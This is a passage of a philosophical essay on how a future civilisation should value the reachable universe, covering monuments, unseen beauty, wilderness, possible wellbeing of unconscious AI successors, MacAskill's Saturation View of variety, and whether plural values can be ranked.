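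The carving is also an achievement by Bradford's definition, because it is difficult and its makers know what they are doing. But an achievement consists in doing something, and the last people will still have carved the moon even if a comet strikes it a year later. Its value as an achievement could therefore make the carving worth doing without giving anyone a reason to protect the result. Kahane observes that people build large monuments partly because a pyramid is a greater achievement than an equivalent miniature. That reason for size would disappear in a civilisation with self-copying machines, for which carving a moon might be no harder than carving a pebble. If such machines filled a galaxy with monuments, the only achievement would be the design of the machines.

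Finally, the makers wanted the moon to last. If satisfied desires make a life go well, and if events after death can satisfy them, the moon benefits its makers for as long as it lasts. Because the benefit goes to the makers, it would not show that the moon itself had any value. A designer could also produce this kind of benefit with few resources, by creating minds whose only desire was for a small statue to stand forever.

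The best explanations of why building the monument is not absurd seem to be that it is an achievement and that its makers wished for it. Neither gives a civilisation much reason to spend a galaxy on monuments, because a modest monument can be a great achievement and most people's wishes are modest.

The largest works of art would be too large for anyone to see in full, even if their makers survived. A civilisation might arrange stars in a pattern that its members could admire from a few thousand light years away. But if it arranged galaxies in a pattern across the whole affectable universe, light from one side would never reach the other, because the space between them would expand too fast. The artists could build a model and look at that. If the model didn't give them everything they wanted, they must think that the pattern is worth having even though no one will see all of it.

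### Trillions of canyons

Kahane argues against valuing unseen things because there are so many of them. If the Grand Canyon has value apart from its visitors, then so does the vast Valles Marineris on Mars, and so do probably trillions of canyons and mountains on unnamed planets. Supernovas and black holes would seem to have value too. However little each is worth, together they might be worth more than all the life on Earth.

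Even if an unseen canyon has very little value, many of them together could have a lot. Suppose each has one trillionth of the value of one person's enjoyment of a canyon. If each of the 10²² stars within reach has one planet with one canyon, their combined value equals that of ten billion people enjoying a canyon. Adding more stars would raise the total without limit.

Kahane finds this absurd. He thinks God should clearly choose a universe with dull landscapes and sentient life over a barren one full of elaborate chasms. He adds that it would be very peculiar to answer the problem of evil by saying that the beauty of the universe easily outweighs our suffering. He sees two ways to avoid these conclusions. We could deny that canyons have any value except as objects of contemplation, or we could say that their value is of a lower order, so that no number of canyons could outweigh the value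 of rational, sentient beings. A bounded view also avoids them, because the first thousand canyons might matter but the next trillion would add almost nothing.

But a huge total would not by itself give anyone a reason to leave the canyons alone. A civilisation that settles a planet gives up at most that planet's scenery. On the figures above, it loses a trillionth of a unit, while a single resident enjoying the view is worth a whole unit. Settling a trillion planets multiplies both sides by a trillion, so the gain still far exceeds the loss. Someone who values unseen beauty would favour leaving a star alone only if they thought its planets' scenery was worth more than anything a civilisation could do with the star, and Moore's view in 1903 was far weaker than that.

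If the value of unseen beauty adds up across objects, a civilisation might also want to manufacture it. Kahane quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that Isaac Newton was much smaller than a hippopotamus, and sees no reason to think that size matters in itself. A statue twice as tall takes eight times as much stone, and if beauty is a matter of proportion, it is no more beautiful. The most efficient plan would probably be to turn planets into microscopic sculptures that nobody would see, each as small as a beautiful thing can be. Hedonists arrive at hedonium by the same reasoning, with pleasure in place of beauty. Hardly anybody who cares about unseen mountains would want planets used this way, which suggests that they don't think beauty should be produced in the largest possible quantity.

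Monists can value unobserved things too. Kelly (2014), in *Value Monism, Richness, And Environmental Ethics*, argues that a rainforest makes the world better whether or not it benefits people, and that a single property, richness, could explain the value of forests, art and love. The theory starts from an old idea about beauty, that the parts of a good work belong together like the parts of a living body. A bare canyon is presumably much less rich than a forest by that standard. Someone maximising richness would therefore have a reason to cover dead planets with something at least as intricate as a rainforest, and no general reason to leave them as they are.

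### Leaving galaxies alone

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some people find intrinsic value in wilderness untouched by humans. They want neither more nature nor a better version of it. Nobody can create this kind of value. A galaxy that no civilisation has reached already has as much of it as it ever will, and settlers can only reduce it. This view leads to the idea of turning most of the reachable universe into a nature preserve.

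This is a different ideal from Moore's, although both can lead people to admire an empty planet. Moore thought we should make the world more beautiful if we could do nothing better, so he would presumably have approved of landscaping a dull planet. If an asteroid were on course to hit a magnificent canyon, someone who valued the canyon's beauty would want to deflect the asteroid, while someone who valued its wildness would let it strike.

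Lupisella points out in *Cosmocultural Evolution* that people have already begun to ask whether to preserve parts of space. Space agencies take substantial measures to avoid contaminating certain environments, but mainly for scientific reasons, so their rules treat untouched places as useful rather than good in themselves. Lupisella also describes cosmocentrism, a worldview that makes the universe its first priority. He thinks we can say with confidence that the universe contains value through beings like us, who can find things valuable, and he allows that their culture might eventually shape the whole universe. A cosmocentrist who shares this view could see settling the universe as better than leaving it alone.

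The amount of space to set aside depends on whether the value of untouched nature is linear or bounded. If each wild galaxy is worth as much as the last, and worth more than a settled one, people should leave them all unsettled. If a good sample is enough, a civilisation could protect one galaxy in a thousand. That would leave about 20 million galaxies untouched and 99.9 percent of the resources for the other values.

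Valuing wilderness might not require a civilisation to protect any reachable galaxies. Most of the galaxies that telescopes can see are already out of reach and will be free of human interference forever. Someone who only wants the universe to contain plenty of wilderness already has it, so the case for protecting reachable galaxies must rest on something else. One possible argument is that each wild place has its own claim to protection. Another is that nature deserves respect, so destroying it is wrong even though nobody has to create more. Respect of this kind restricts what a civilisation may do to the places it reaches, instead of giving it a quantity to maximise.

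### A civilisation with nobody in it

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society far more advanced than ours, full of intricate and intelligent structures, in which nothing is conscious and nobody is there to benefit. He called it a Disneyland without children. Such a society could arise without anyone wanting it. If people could copy and edit minds, competition would favour the minds that did the most work for the least computing power. Firms might replace whole minds with combinations of specialised modules, such as one for planning and another for negotiating, and the most productive combination need not be conscious.

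The comparison makes the society sound worthless, because Disneyland exists for visitors to enjoy. But Bostrom's machines might have purposes of their own. They might prove deep theorems, rescue each other's damaged ships, and spend centuries completing projects they planned themselves. A historian studying them from outside might find their past as eventful as ours. Ross would have to decide whether this universe contained minds.

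You could apply Moore's method and ask whether the machines' galaxy is better than one containing only rocks. But anyone who pictures machines rescuing each other will tend to picture them caring, and caring is hard to imagine without feeling. It may help to consider a history in which the theorems contain errors, the ships never return, and every project fails, though no machine is ever disappointed. If that history seems no worse than the successful one, it is hard to argue that the successes were good in themselves. People who think the failures are a misfortune for the machines have some reason to think that unconscious beings can be well or badly off.

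### Welfare without feelings

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend this possibility in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). Their main examples are language agents, programs that give a language model a memory and a way to form and carry out plans. Their argument can be condensed as follows:

1. A system has beliefs and desires if it has internal states that guide its behaviour in the way beliefs and desires do.
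2. Some existing language agents seem to have such states.
3. On preference satisfaction and objective list theories, satisfied desires or goods such as knowledge and achievement make a life go better.
4. A system could have these things without being conscious.
5. Therefore some AI systems may have wellbeing even if they feel nothing.

They conclude that there is a significant probability that some systems have wellbeing or soon will, but they do not claim to have proved that any do.

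A critic can reject the second step and say that a language agent only produces the words that a character with desires would produce. That may be true of a particular program, but the objection is weaker for machines in the distant future. A machine that spent a thousand years steering a fleet towards another galaxy, and overcame every obstacle on the way, would clearly have a goal.

The main dispute is over the fourth step. Van der Deijl's example of the stone is weaker evidence that wellbeing requires consciousness than it seemed, because a stone lacks beliefs, goals and projects as well as feelings, and we can't tell from it which of these absences matters. Bostrom's machines are a better test, because they lack only feelings. Gwen Bradford argues in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity* (2023) that philosophers are not entitled to assume that wellbeing requires consciousness without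 a compelling reason.

If the goods are not experiences, it is hard to say what consciousness would contribute. Suppose an engineer gives every machine one constant experience, a faint hum, that has no effect on what the machine does. If consciousness is just a condition that a being must meet before anything can benefit it, then the machines' knowledge and successes begin to benefit them as soon as the hum starts. That seems arbitrary, because the hum has nothing to do with what they know.

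Hybrid theories avoid this result. They hold that knowledge is good for someone only when they enjoy it, so neither the silent machines nor the humming ones gain anything, but a machine that enjoyed its theorems would. This is a principled reason for requiring consciousness, but only for people who accept such a theory. Someone who thinks that an unhappy scientist's discovery made her life better, although she never enjoyed it, needs another explanation of why the same discovery doesn't benefit a machine.

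Wellbeing without feelings could also be very easy to produce. Thermostats and companies have something like goals. If simple goals count, a designer could fill a computer with billions of tiny programs that each aim to keep a number above zero and always succeed. Unlike these programs, Parfit's addicts were people, with other desires that might matter more. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that a real desire has to interact with many beliefs and plans, which excludes the thermostat. But the smallest program with real desires might still be far simpler than a person, and a civilisation that wanted to satisfy as many desires as possible would look for it.

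François Kammerer argues in *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022) that if the mind is physical, consciousness is probably not especially important for ethics. When you attend to a pain, it seems utterly unlike any mechanical process, and this may be a large part of why it seems to matter in a way that a computer's error signal doesn't. If the pain is a physical process in your brain, that contrast is misleading, and you have less reason to trust your impression that the pain is especially important. The argument challenges hedonists such as Sinhababu, who rely on introspection to show that pleasure is good.

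One reply is that finding out what pain is made of need not change our opinion of it. People learned that lightning was electricity and were still right to fear it. Kammerer's argument also can't show by itself that unconscious goals have value. At most it removes one reason for ranking feelings above goals, and someone convinced by it might instead become less confident that anything matters.

The question is more pressing because conscious beings may not run the future. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues treat consciousness and robust agency as separate routes by which AI systems could come to matter morally. If agency is enough, unconscious machines that inherited the galaxies might achieve most of what objective list theorists hope for, and might do so more efficiently than we could because they would spend no resources on feelings. If consciousness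 is necessary, the same machines could settle 20 billion galaxies, complete every science and be perfectly loyal to one another, but on Sidgwick's view or Moore's later one, the result would be worth no more than the bare rock they started with.

Nobody could tell from the machines' success which of these had happened. An unconscious machine could build ships as well as a conscious one, and if it had learned to speak from human writing, it might describe feelings just as fluently. People who hand over the endowment without settling the matter could try to make sure that their successors are conscious, so that they would have both feelings and goals. But conscious successors could also suffer, and someone who thinks that only suffering counts would prefer Bostrom's Disneyland to almost any inhabited future, since nothing in it could be in pain.

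## Is variety valuable in itself?

Even if our successors are conscious and none of them suffers, they might all be the same, since a civilisation that cared only about total wellbeing would fill every galaxy with whatever kind of life produced wellbeing most efficiently. Many people feel that such a future would be missing something, however good those lives were. It would lack variety, which is an odd sort of good because it does not belong to any one life, and the inhabitants of a varied universe might never notice it.

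### From varied lives to identical ones

The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem in *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), which presents a theory he developed with Christian Tarsney. He compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, hardly any two of them alike, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, there are just as many people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

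MacAskill's intuition is that Variety is better. But almost every prominent theory about the value of populations accepts two principles that together imply the opposite. According to Pareto, if two worlds contain the same individuals, and one world is better for some of them and worse for none, then that world is better. According to Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each level of wellbeing. With some numbers added, the argument goes like this:

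1. Start with Variety, and suppose it contains a million people whose wellbeing ranges from 90 to 100.
2. Raise everyone to 100 while leaving them as different from each other as before. Some people are better off and nobody is worse off, so by Pareto the world has improved.
3. Replace these people with a million copies of the person who was at 100 to begin with. The world still has a million people at 100, so by Anonymity it is exactly as good as before.
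4. Therefore Homogeneity is better than Variety.

Anyone who prefers Variety has to find a mistake in this argument. Step 2 looks sound, because people keep their differences and do better. The mistake must be in Anonymity, which ignores everything about a life except how well it goes. MacAskill replaces both principles with weaker ones that apply only when the kinds of life stay the same. Step 2 would still be an improvement, but a change that made everyone slightly better off and far more alike might not be. Strictly speaking, this means giving up welfarism, since two worlds can now differ in value even if the people in them are equally well off. MacAskill thinks he keeps the spirit of welfarism, because in his theory only facts about beings with wellbeing matter.

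One reader of MacAskill's follow-up post, also called *The Saturation View*, offered a different response. If close relationships make a life go better, and a relationship with a copy of yourself can't be as good as one with somebody else, then filling the universe with copies of one person would not be best even by ordinary standards. A civilisation would have to copy whole communities instead. The reader found that much less disturbing, and thought that endless copies of an improved Earth might be no worse than a more varied universe. Much of the horror of Homogeneity may come from imagining that everyone you meet is you. People who still object to the billionth identical Earth, where nobody is lonely or bored, seem to value variety itself.

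### Useful, or good in itself?

MacAskill considers two ways to explain away the intuition that variety is valuable in itself. Variety may be valuable only as a means, because it helps people explore and learn. Or it may be only a hedge, since we don't know what is valuable and a diverse future is more likely to contain something valuable.

The Cosmos Institute essay *Optimization and its Discontents* develops the idea that variety is useful, drawing on Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill. Humboldt thought that people need varied situations to develop their powers. Mill thought that nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit them, so societies find out by letting people try "experiments in living". On this account, people need variety to discover what is worth wanting. That is a good reason for a young civilisation to stay diverse. But if people learned after a million years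 which life was best, they would have no further reason to live the others, unless they could never be sure that the experiment was over. The hedging explanation has the same limit, because people need a hedge less as they become more certain.

MacAskill thinks Homogeneity still seems worse after allowing for both explanations. In his first argument, he imagines a moment of falling in love, or of sudden insight, that is far more wonderful than anything anyone has yet felt. Another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources, so the universe consists of the better moment repeated, and the first one never happens. This feels to him like a tremendous loss.

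A commenter on the EA Forum's version of *The Saturation View* reversed the example by imagining the worst possible torture and one that is very slightly less bad. The commenter would rather have the lesser torture forever than alternate between the two, and suspects that we only like variety because we have so often found it pleasant. MacAskill would choose the lesser torture too, since he is inclined to think that varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering, so the reversal proves less than it seems to. The suspicion about where the intuition comes from is harder to dismiss, and the thought experiment doesn't answer it.

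MacAskill also appeals to choices within a single life. He thinks that most people, if they could live for an enormous time, would choose many different wonderful experiences over reliving their best possible moment again and again, even if they never got bored of it. He connects this with an old way of making ethics impartial, in which you judge an outcome by imagining that you will live through every life in it. By that method, if you would want variety in your own life, you should also want it across everyone's.

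Several critics reply that nobody can imagine repetition without boredom, so we judge repetition worse because of a boredom that the example has already ruled out. Another commenter, discussing *The Saturation View* on LessWrong, proposed a cleaner test. Suppose you can have an amazing experience or a slightly less amazing one, and you won't remember having had either before. The commenter would choose the amazing one, and presumably would do so every time, and so would live a life of repetition.

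This is a good test for someone choosing the next hour, but someone planning a whole life in advance might choose differently, because they can see what the hourly chooser has forgotten. MacAskill's argument requires that the planner is right and that the planner's reasons apply to many lives as well as to one. It is doubtful that they do. People care about the shape of a life partly because its stages are connected, as when an apprentice becomes a master and remembers having been clumsy. Strangers in galaxies that will never exchange a signal have no such connection.

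### The original and the copies

MacAskill's third argument is that some things seem to gain special value from existing at all. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any replica, and the first expedition to reach the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. If this is true of statues and expeditions, it may also be true of lives and experiences.

Both examples are less helpful than they look. As with the carved moon, people may value the *David* partly for its history, which a replica would lack even if the original were gone. It would be fairer to compare the tenth replica with the ten-thousandth. It seems plausible that the ten-thousandth adds less, but that may be because everyone who wanted to see one already has. Novelty alone can also be worthless. The EA Forum commenter imagined a polar bear taking a route across the Arctic that no bear had taken before, with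 no effect on anybody's wellbeing, and did not care at all. MacAskill can answer that case because he allows that the *David* may matter for making a new type of experience possible, which the bear's route need not do.

In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai used a thought experiment to test whether identical copies of a world each count in full. You learn that you live in one of a hundred identical simulations and that the organisation running them is almost out of money. It can keep one simulation and shut down the other 99, or take a bet with a 1 percent chance of saving all hundred and a 99 percent chance of losing them all. On average one simulation survives either way, so anyone who counts every copy in full should be indifferent. Dai preferred to keep one for certain and guessed that most people would agree.

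The example isn't a pure test, because the person choosing also wants to live, and one surviving copy feels like survival. But a commenter added that indifference would look more reasonable if somebody else were certain to keep another fifty copies running. That is what you would expect if each copy adds less than the one before, since the fifty safe copies would already supply most of what copies can add.

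MacAskill thinks copies lose value much more slowly than this. In his view, a second copy of a blissful life adds almost as much as the first, so his theory would barely favour keeping one simulation for certain. Believers in Unification think an exact copy adds nothing, but that a copy counts in full if one background object is a different colour. The ideal universe might then contain a trillion copies of the same blissful life that differ only in the colour of the wallpaper. MacAskill tried to base his theory on Unification while drafting it, but he wanted a different sort of variety.

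### Lighting up the landscape

MacAskill's theory, the Saturation View, makes a world better when good experiences are spread over many different types. It works in five steps:

1. Every experience has a type, which covers such things as whether it is joyful or awestruck, visual or musical, simple or complex. How good the experience is does not form part of its type.
2. The types make up a landscape, in which similar types lie close together.
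3. Each good experience adds intensity to its own location and to nearby ones, in proportion to how good it is.
4. A function converts the intensity at each location into brightness. Extra intensity always adds some brightness, but less and less of it, and the brightness never reaches a fixed ceiling.
5. The value of the world is the total brightness of the landscape, minus a matching total for bad experiences.

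Let I(s) be the intensity at location s, f the function that converts intensity into brightness, and C(s) the most value that the location can hold. A world with only good experiences then has the value V = ∫ C(s) f(I(s)) ds, the sum of the contributions of every location.

Forethought illustrates this with a landscape of nine cells in a three-by-three square. Brightness is f(x) = x/(x + 1), where x is intensity, so an intensity of 1 gives a brightness of 0.5, an intensity of 3 gives 0.75, and brightness never reaches 1. The middle cell is for experiences that are barely good. An experience in any of the eight outer cells divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally.

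Suppose a monoculture puts 54 units of welfare in the middle cell of one side. The welfare spreads evenly over that cell and the five it touches, so six cells receive 9 units each and the other three receive none. Since f(9) is 0.9, the world is worth 6 × 0.9, or 5.4.

Now spread the same 54 units equally over the eight outer cells. Each corner ends up with an intensity of 3.94, each side cell with 6.75, and the centre, which all eight light up, with 11.25. Their brightnesses are 0.797, 0.871 and 0.918. Four corners, four sides and one centre make about 7.59. The same calculation for other amounts gives these values:

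| Total welfare | All in one side cell | Spread over the eight outer cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 20 | 4.62 | 6.04 |
| 54 | 5.40 | 7.59 |
| Any amount | always below 6 | always below 9 |

When there is little welfare, variety hardly matters. But 20 units spread over the outer cells are worth more than any quantity of the single type, even enough to fill every galaxy.

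In the toy version, a monoculture does fairly well because one type lights up two thirds of the landscape. MacAskill supposes that the real landscape has room for at least trillions of trillions of types, and that each experience lights up only a tiny part of it. On that assumption, a single perfect life copied forever would achieve almost none of the possible value. Even a very diverse future could leave most of the landscape dark if all its inhabitants descended from humans and resembled them even loosely, because it would contain no really alien forms of joy.

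MacAskill's preferred version of the view that variety is valuable counts only experiences, so someone who believes that only conscious states matter can adopt it and still refuse to fill the universe with hedonium. Even a hedonist could adopt it, by measuring an experience's intensity by its pleasantness and treating different pleasures as different types. Such a hedonist would still believe that only pleasure is good, but would no longer assume that pleasures simply add up. A purist may object that nobody feels the variety itself, but this is also true of the total amount of pleasure in the universe, which ordinary hedonists want to increase.

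Pluralists who think that goods simply add up, by contrast, still have to copy their best civilisation. People who agree about whether only feelings matter can therefore still disagree about the value of variety, and so want completely different universes.

### A cup, a ball and a shoe

Variety can also matter among things that feel nothing. Thomas Aquinas remarked that even if an angel is better than a stone, two angels need not be better than one angel and one stone. Baum and Owe (2024) defend a very general version of this thought in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*. They imagine that the universe is about to be destroyed and that humanity can save three household objects in an indestructible capsule, which nobody will ever open. They would save a cup, a ball and a shoe rather than three cups.

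Those objects would be the last relics of humanity, so their connection with us might explain the preference. Baum and Owe therefore repeat the thought experiment with three invented things, a blargh, a criftula and a dombit. We know only that these differ from each other. Baum and Owe would still send one of each, and would still hope for one of each if a random process made the choice. They conclude that diversity has intrinsic value.

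Using invented objects removes the connection with humanity, but it makes hedging a reason to choose variety again. If you have no idea what a blargh is, sending three of them risks filling the capsule with worthless things, while sending one of each object makes it more likely that at least one is worth having. On MacAskill's experiential version, the capsule would have no value unless something in it was conscious.

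Baum and Owe lean towards thinking that more diversity is always better, but they don't simply want as many types as possible. Given a hundred objects, they would choose 80 to 90 different types, with several of some and one of others, because a collection with exactly one of everything has a rather monotonous pattern. MacAskill's grid doesn't accommodate that preference, since it generally assigns more value to an even spread.

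Views differ more when diversity competes with other goods. Baum and Owe imagine a genie that will rearrange the whole cosmos in whatever way is morally best, which might mean covering it with copies of one excellent thing. One of them would use diversity only to break ties, while the other would give up some of the other goods for it, but not much. Both believe that diversity matters in itself, yet both would accept a universe far more repetitive than MacAskill's. People can easily agree that one of each is better when variety requires no sacrifice, and still disagree about whether 20 varied units of welfare can outweigh any number of identical ones.

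### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety requires making somebody's life worse without making anyone else's better. You could tell that person that the universe is now more varied, but nobody in it benefits.

MacAskill replies that every value besides wellbeing has this consequence. If art or wild nature matters in itself, it can be worth a small loss to people, so rejecting variety on these grounds means rejecting them too. He also returns to the choice within a single life, where giving up endless repetition of your best moment for variety makes some moments worse than they could have been. He argues that this gives no legitimate ground for complaint, because your life as a whole is richer. Perhaps, morally speaking, all beings are living one life, in which case a being whose life is worse for the sake of variety has no legitimate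 complaint either.

MacAskill admits that he wouldn't want to rely too heavily on that idea. He is right, because a person who loses out for the sake of strangers is not compensated by the strangers' gains as they would be by their own. His first reply is better, though it will persuade only people who already accept that something can be good without benefiting anyone.

The objection is weaker than it sounds when applied to the endowment, because the two futures would mostly have different inhabitants, as in Parfit's case of the wasteful society. It is easier to identify someone who is harmed, as Thornley's objection requires, among people who are already alive. MacAskill concedes that if we count variety across whole lives, we should sometimes help "weirdos", whose lives are very unusual, over "normies" who are worse off and would gain more. This is a major reason he counts experiences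 instead, since even ordinary people have unusual moments. Even so, once a common kind of joy has added nearly all the value it can, a small rare pleasure for one person can still take priority over a great common one for another.

A related worry is that the theory favours inequality. If a billion people have similar, moderately good lives, the theory might recommend giving all the spare resources to one person, because there are no tycoons yet. MacAskill answers that an experience is not a new type just because the person having it is better off, so the tycoon's life would have to be different in kind. If it were, the unequal world could be better, but inequality is never an improvement when variety stays the same.

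### Who draws the map?

MacAskill's fourth argument for variety is that it helps with other problems, the best known of which is the Repugnant Conclusion. This is Derek Parfit's name for the claim that for any population of wonderful lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Anyone who simply adds up wellbeing has to accept this claim. On the nine-cell grid it is false, because barely good experiences can light up only the middle cell. However many there are, their total value stays below 1, while a varied population with excellent lives can approach 9.

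The grid gives this result because MacAskill designed it to. The full theory likewise assumes that barely good experiences can cover only a limited part of the landscape. An EA Forum critic called this an ad hoc patch, and thought it equally plausible that mediocre experiences come in more varieties than excellent ones. Cosmos Institute makes the broader complaint that a theorist who draws the landscape to match his own intuitions will get the results he wants, and that the people whose discoveries might correct it haven't been born yet.

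MacAskill writes that the types and distances are, for now, "just" mathematical structures that produce the theory he is looking for. He sees nothing wrong in using considered judgement to settle what counts as variety worth having, since that is itself a question about value. He also offers some independent support, noting that a bike ride can be barely pleasant but a flash of creative insight can't, and that it is hard to think of many experiences that exist *only* in barely pleasant forms.

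That is suggestive, but it covers only simple experiences. A later commenter on *The Saturation View* pointed out that there may be no limit to how complicated an experience can be. If so, a civilisation could create endless people whose lives contain unique joys and miseries that almost cancel out. Because each experience would be different, their value might keep adding up, and the Repugnant Conclusion would return. MacAskill can reply that most of these differences are too trivial to count, like the shades of wallpaper. He also accepts that a version of the conclusion follows for lives with great ups and downs, and does not find it repugnant.

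It is legitimate to draw the landscape to fit one's judgements, since all moral theories have to be tested against judgements at some point. But doing so weakens the fourth argument. If MacAskill has to build the denial of the Repugnant Conclusion into the landscape, then the theory's success in avoiding that conclusion is little evidence that variety is valuable.

The ceiling on brightness is a further assumption. Each extra copy can add less than the last even if brightness rises without limit. Suppose brightness were the square root of intensity. With 54 units of welfare, the varied world would still be better than the monoculture, by about 21.7 to 18, but a monoculture with 80 units would overtake it. People who value variety can therefore believe that enough copies of one excellent life would make up for the lack of variety.

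### Aliens and ancient Egyptians

On the Saturation View, the value of a new experience depends on how many similar ones there are elsewhere. Choosing between futures therefore means considering lives that the choice doesn't affect, which you could ignore if you were just adding up wellbeing. The lives of ancient Egyptians, or of aliens in galaxies that nobody will ever see, could change which future we ought to create, and we might never be able to find out whether they do.

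Forethought argues that anyone who values variety must accept that the value of what we create depends on what exists elsewhere, since variety is a matter of how things differ from each other. The effect is also quite limited, because aliens matter to our choice only if their experiences resemble the ones we might create. Otherwise, their value and ours add together. And if trillions of exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem natural to take that into account and try something new. MacAskill also prefers a function in which value rises almost linearly until the number of near-copies is enormous, so adding up wellbeing would be accurate enough for ordinary purposes, as Newton's mechanics is.

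These replies deal well with the Egyptians, but less well with the possibility that the universe is infinite and contains every possible experience infinitely many times. The whole landscape would then already be as bright as it can get, and nothing anyone did could improve it. Bostrom raised the same possibility against Unification. On MacAskill's theory, people could still cause new pain and pleasure, but this might not make the world any worse or better.

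MacAskill thinks we may well live in such a universe. He says we could either accept that a landscape can't be improved once every location is full, or measure intensity with hyperreal numbers. He leans towards the second option. Hyperreal numbers include infinite quantities and infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction, so one more joy would make the world better by an infinitesimal amount. He points out that these tiny differences only break ties between worlds with the same ordinary value. But if every location is already full, all the worlds we could bring about are tied, and the infinitesimal differences settle every comparison between them. Some of those comparisons depend on an arbitrary mathematical choice, a problem he had raised against rival theories of infinite value.

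### Varied and uniform hells

MacAskill regards very bad worlds as the strongest objection to his theory, and he describes two. In Diverse Hell, Satan tortures each of an enormous number of people in a distinctive way. In Uniform Hell, the same number of people are exact copies of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. MacAskill has a weak intuition that Diverse Hell is worse, even though its inhabitants suffer slightly less. Baum and Owe tentatively agree that if three people must be in agony, it is better for them to have the same kind of pain, but many others see no difference.

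If suffering saturates as happiness does, the view can have the dreadful implication that adding a lot of suffering and a little happiness improves the world. Suppose one side cell of the nine-cell grid contains 54 units of suffering, and there is no happiness anywhere. The world is then worth −5.4. Doubling the suffering lowers its value to about −5.68, a drop of only 0.28, even though the second 54 units are as terrible for the people who feel them as the first 54 were. Adding one unit of happiness would raise the value by 0.86, so adding both would be an improvement. For similar reasons, a commenter on *The Saturation View* worried that the suffering of billions of farm animals would count for less because so much of it is alike.

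MacAskill points out that one could treat all suffering as a single type. Varied tortures would then be no worse than uniform ones, but if there were still a limit on how bad things could get, additional suffering would count for less and less. Removing the limit solves that problem, but then a tiny chance of vast suffering could outweigh almost anything. For example, a guarantee of a billion galaxies of suffering could be better than near-certain bliss across a billion billion galaxies, if the bliss came with a minuscule risk of creating an unimaginably large number of lives that were very slightly bad.

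MacAskill argues that any theory that limits how bad things can get will have this kind of trouble if we weigh outcomes by their probabilities. He suggests setting the limit so low that suffering would lose its weight only when there were astronomical numbers of near-identical victims. That would avoid the problem in any world we are used to, but it could still arise for a civilisation that could copy minds across 20 billion galaxies.

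## Can several values be ranked well enough to be optimised?

The Saturation View makes room for variety, but it still gives every world a single score. Pluralists may have no such score. If happiness, knowledge and friendship are separate goods, somebody planning a galaxy has to decide how much happiness to give up for a gain in knowledge, and monists doubt that anyone can do this rationally. Their argument goes like this:

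1. Nobody can pick the best use of a galaxy without comparing the possible uses.
2. Comparing two things requires a common measure.
3. Irreducibly different goods have no common measure.
4. Therefore, if pluralism is true, nobody can pick the best use of a galaxy.

Bernard Williams called the assumption in step 2 "at once very powerful and utterly baseless" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A city choosing a bridge weighs beauty against price without treating beauty as a kind of money, or both as amounts of some third thing.

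### What would stop an optimiser?

Heathwood finds it plausible that there is no answer to whether you got more enjoyment or more understanding out of yesterday, just as there is no answer to whether the earth's speed is greater than its size. If so, enjoyment and understanding have no shared unit. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such goods incommensurable. She calls two options incomparable only if no relation of value, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them. Other writers use these words differently, which has caused much confusion.

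In *Reason and Justice* (2016), the economist Amartya Sen thinks philosophers have made far too much of the lack of a common unit. If you love bananas and hate apples, you can choose a banana without finding a unit that measures both. Hedonists may lack a unit too, if Knutsson's doubts are right. Franz Brentano thought it foolish to say that someone enjoyed a Beethoven symphony 127 times as much as a good cigar, though they might well enjoy it more.

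A stronger claim is that some pairs of plans can't be ranked. If so, a pluralist's ranking would have gaps, but the planner could still compare many other plans. Optimising would become impossible only if plans that traded one value for another could never be ranked, and that is very hard to believe. In Heathwood's example, understanding Einstein's theory of relativity is surely better than enjoying one lick of a lollipop. Likewise, anyone who values both knowledge and pleasure will think a galaxy of flourishing scientists is better than one contented mouse.

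Even someone who rejected all such trade-offs could rule out plans that did worse by every value. But Chang thinks that adding pleasure to a life and changing nothing else might make it worse by upsetting its balance. Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz reply that balance must then be one of the values, so the life has improved in one respect but got worse in another.

### One scale, many goods

Suppose a planner's ranking has no gaps. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about rankings of prospects, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. It requires four conditions:

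- Of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, provided that the rest of the gamble is the same.

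If a ranking meets these conditions, some function u assigns each outcome a number so that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected value, Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), is higher. The zero and unit of u are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales.

A planner can score outcomes on a single scale without being a monist. Suppose the planner thinks a galaxy of happy scholars is the best outcome and an empty galaxy the worst, and gives them the numbers 1 and 0. If the planner also thinks a galaxy of hedonium is exactly as good as a 60 percent chance of the scholars and a 40 percent chance of an empty galaxy, hedonium gets 0.6. That number only summarises how the planner ranks gambles. The planner may value happiness, knowledge and twenty other things, and 0.6 is not an amount of any of them, or of some deeper good that makes them all valuable.

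The philosopher James Griffin reached a similar conclusion without using gambles. He thought we could rank different goods by considering what each is like, and that quantities of value come from the ranking. This would give us what he called a super-scale without a super-value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this, because Griffin's scale measures "worth to one's life", which sounds very like a super-value. The same objection doesn't apply to the theorem, because its function only represents the ranking.

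But the theorem doesn't cover every pluralist. Someone who thinks the smallest gain in knowledge outweighs any amount of pleasure can rank every galaxy, but violates the third condition. The first condition assumes there are no gaps, so the theorem doesn't help a planner who finds two plans impossible to rank.

### Plans that nothing beats

Sen imagines a man called Ashraf who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, which would kill nobody, or from murdering a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. After thinking as hard as he can, Ashraf may conclude that neither choice is at least as good as the other. He can still be sure that losing Nineveh would be better than losing the whole of Iraq.

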